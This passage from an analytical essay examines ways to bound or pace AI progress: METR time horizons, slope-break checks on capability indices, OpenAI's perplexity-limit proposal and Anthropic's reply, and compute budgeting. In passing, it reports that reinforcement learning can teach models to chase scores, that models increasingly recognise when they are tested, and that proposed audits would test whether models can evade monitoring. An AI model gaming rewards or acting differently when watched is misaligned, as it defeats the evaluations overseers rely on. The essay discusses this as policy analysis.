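Mythos Preview exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes by April, but METR's bound covered only OpenAI. A government that had treated it as a bound on all AI would have been surprised. Even that comparison is uncertain, because METR's January revision raised the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11% and that of GPT-5 by 55%. On the new tasks, the bound might therefore correspond to anything from 15 to 21 hours. Much of that range is beyond what METR could reliably measure, so there is no clear way to judge how accurate the bound was.

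METR's conclusion about risk has held up better. A year later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Progress is a different measure from the speed of individual researchers, but the estimate makes a tenfold speed-up at OpenAI by spring 2026 look very unlikely.

### Checking for a change of slope

A bound that assumes a steady trend needs a way to detect when the trend breaks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a method summary, describes the one Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' capability scores over time, one before a chosen model and one after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled.

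| Break at | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes are almost identical, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later ones. Opus 4.6 was released only 61 days before Mythos Preview was announced, so a slope of 67.4 points a year amounts to a rise of about 11 points. If Mythos Preview's true score were 3 points lower, the slope would fall to about 49 and the ratio to 3.1. An error of that size is quite possible, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score uncertain.

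Suppose a company had promised to act once the pace of progress doubled. The promise would apply if the break point were set at Opus 4.6, just apply at Sonnet 4.5, and not apply at Opus 4.5. The choice of break point also affects the early trigger. If time horizons had been doubling every seven months and then sped up in the same proportion as the scores, the trigger would fall from 45% of the dangerous level to 23% with a 1.86-fold speedup, and to 3% with a 4.28-fold speedup.

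Later evidence supports the lower ratios. In November, with several more models, METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 since October 2025. A company can guard against the problem by choosing the break point before it sees the new score, because trying many break points and reporting the steepest change will raise an alarm far too often. It can also require several models on each side of the break, but waiting for them delays the warning.

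Even the date of a real change depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

A change in slope also doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by human researchers, not to AI speeding up its own development, a process that could keep raising the pace. The check also reflects only the work that went into a model, because the model's own contribution to research shows up in its successors. According to thezvi, Cotra, who works at METR, concluded in November from its report and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

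### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that AI companies could check much earlier in a model's development. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. Developers then test the model on N tokens it has not seen:

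log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token).

A model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. OpenAI's main test set is its own internal code, on which GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, the typical probability for the correct token was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47% by the same conversion, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

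Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki thinks that AI could bring a sudden run of discoveries in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that research on alignment and monitoring will keep up. Perplexity has a practical advantage over a time horizon, because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends and the test never runs out of hard tasks. In the trigger formula, L would be close to zero for the developer.

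But the formula also requires the perplexity at which a model becomes dangerous, which nobody knows. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values. The proposal lists other weaknesses: companies use different test data, no one knows the lowest achievable loss, and perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining.

The last of these is central to Anthropic's reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's figures. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's capability index.

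| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. At the earlier pace of about 15 points a year, that gain would have taken almost a year and a half. A safety limit has to restrict the most a model can do, but a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a rough minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum.

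Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining showed less misaligned behavior, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This only weakly supports the warning, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

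Companies could also manipulate a model's perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler trick. Some changes are also hard to classify. If a developer divides the same text into 90 tokens instead of 100, a total loss of 90 becomes 1.0 per token instead of 0.9, even though the model predicts the text equally well. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's published curve may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem.

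Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They accept that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but see this as a reason to add other limits. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so capabilities could jump if the limit ended or one company broke it.

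OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are closer than this dispute suggests, because Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to combine an index of finished models' abilities with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies. This combination covers what perplexity misses, but it is limited by the same shortage of hard benchmarks that made Mythos Preview's score uncertain. A sensible arrangement might use perplexity as an early signal and require the slower tests before a company uses the finished model.

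Training compute is an older measure with a similar gap, and Epoch AI describes it as an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level would not have covered them.

### Budgets that depend on AI use

AI companies have to order computing power before they know how many customers will need it. Anthropic reportedly budgeted for at most fourfold revenue growth in 2026, which proved far too low.

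Under the trigger formula, such a miss could leave a company short of computing power for months. Suppose new capacity takes a year to arrive and the company knows its current demand exactly, so L is zero. If demand grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months, the company should order when demand reaches 25% of the new capacity. If demand grows tenfold, it should order at 10%. If it waits for 25% and demand grows tenfold, demand will reach the new capacity after a little over seven months, nearly five months before the equipment arrives.

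A budget that turns out too low may still have been a good decision. A shortage costs a company sales, while unused data centers can leave it with debts it can't pay. If a unit of excess capacity costs twice as much as a unit of shortage, the best plan is to build for the 33rd percentile of forecast demand, which actual demand should exceed two times in three. An investor who reads such a budget as the company's central forecast will expect too little growth.

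The Irish ministry from the opening example has an easier choice, because it can divide its decision. In October it could fund support for the 33% adoption rate that its simplest projection gives for 2027, and hold some money back until Eurostat publishes the 2026 figure in December or January. If that figure were 30% instead of the projected 26.5%, the same method would raise the 2027 forecast by 7 points, to 40%. Holding money back makes sense for vouchers that the ministry can issue within weeks, but training new advisers takes longer and would have to start in October.
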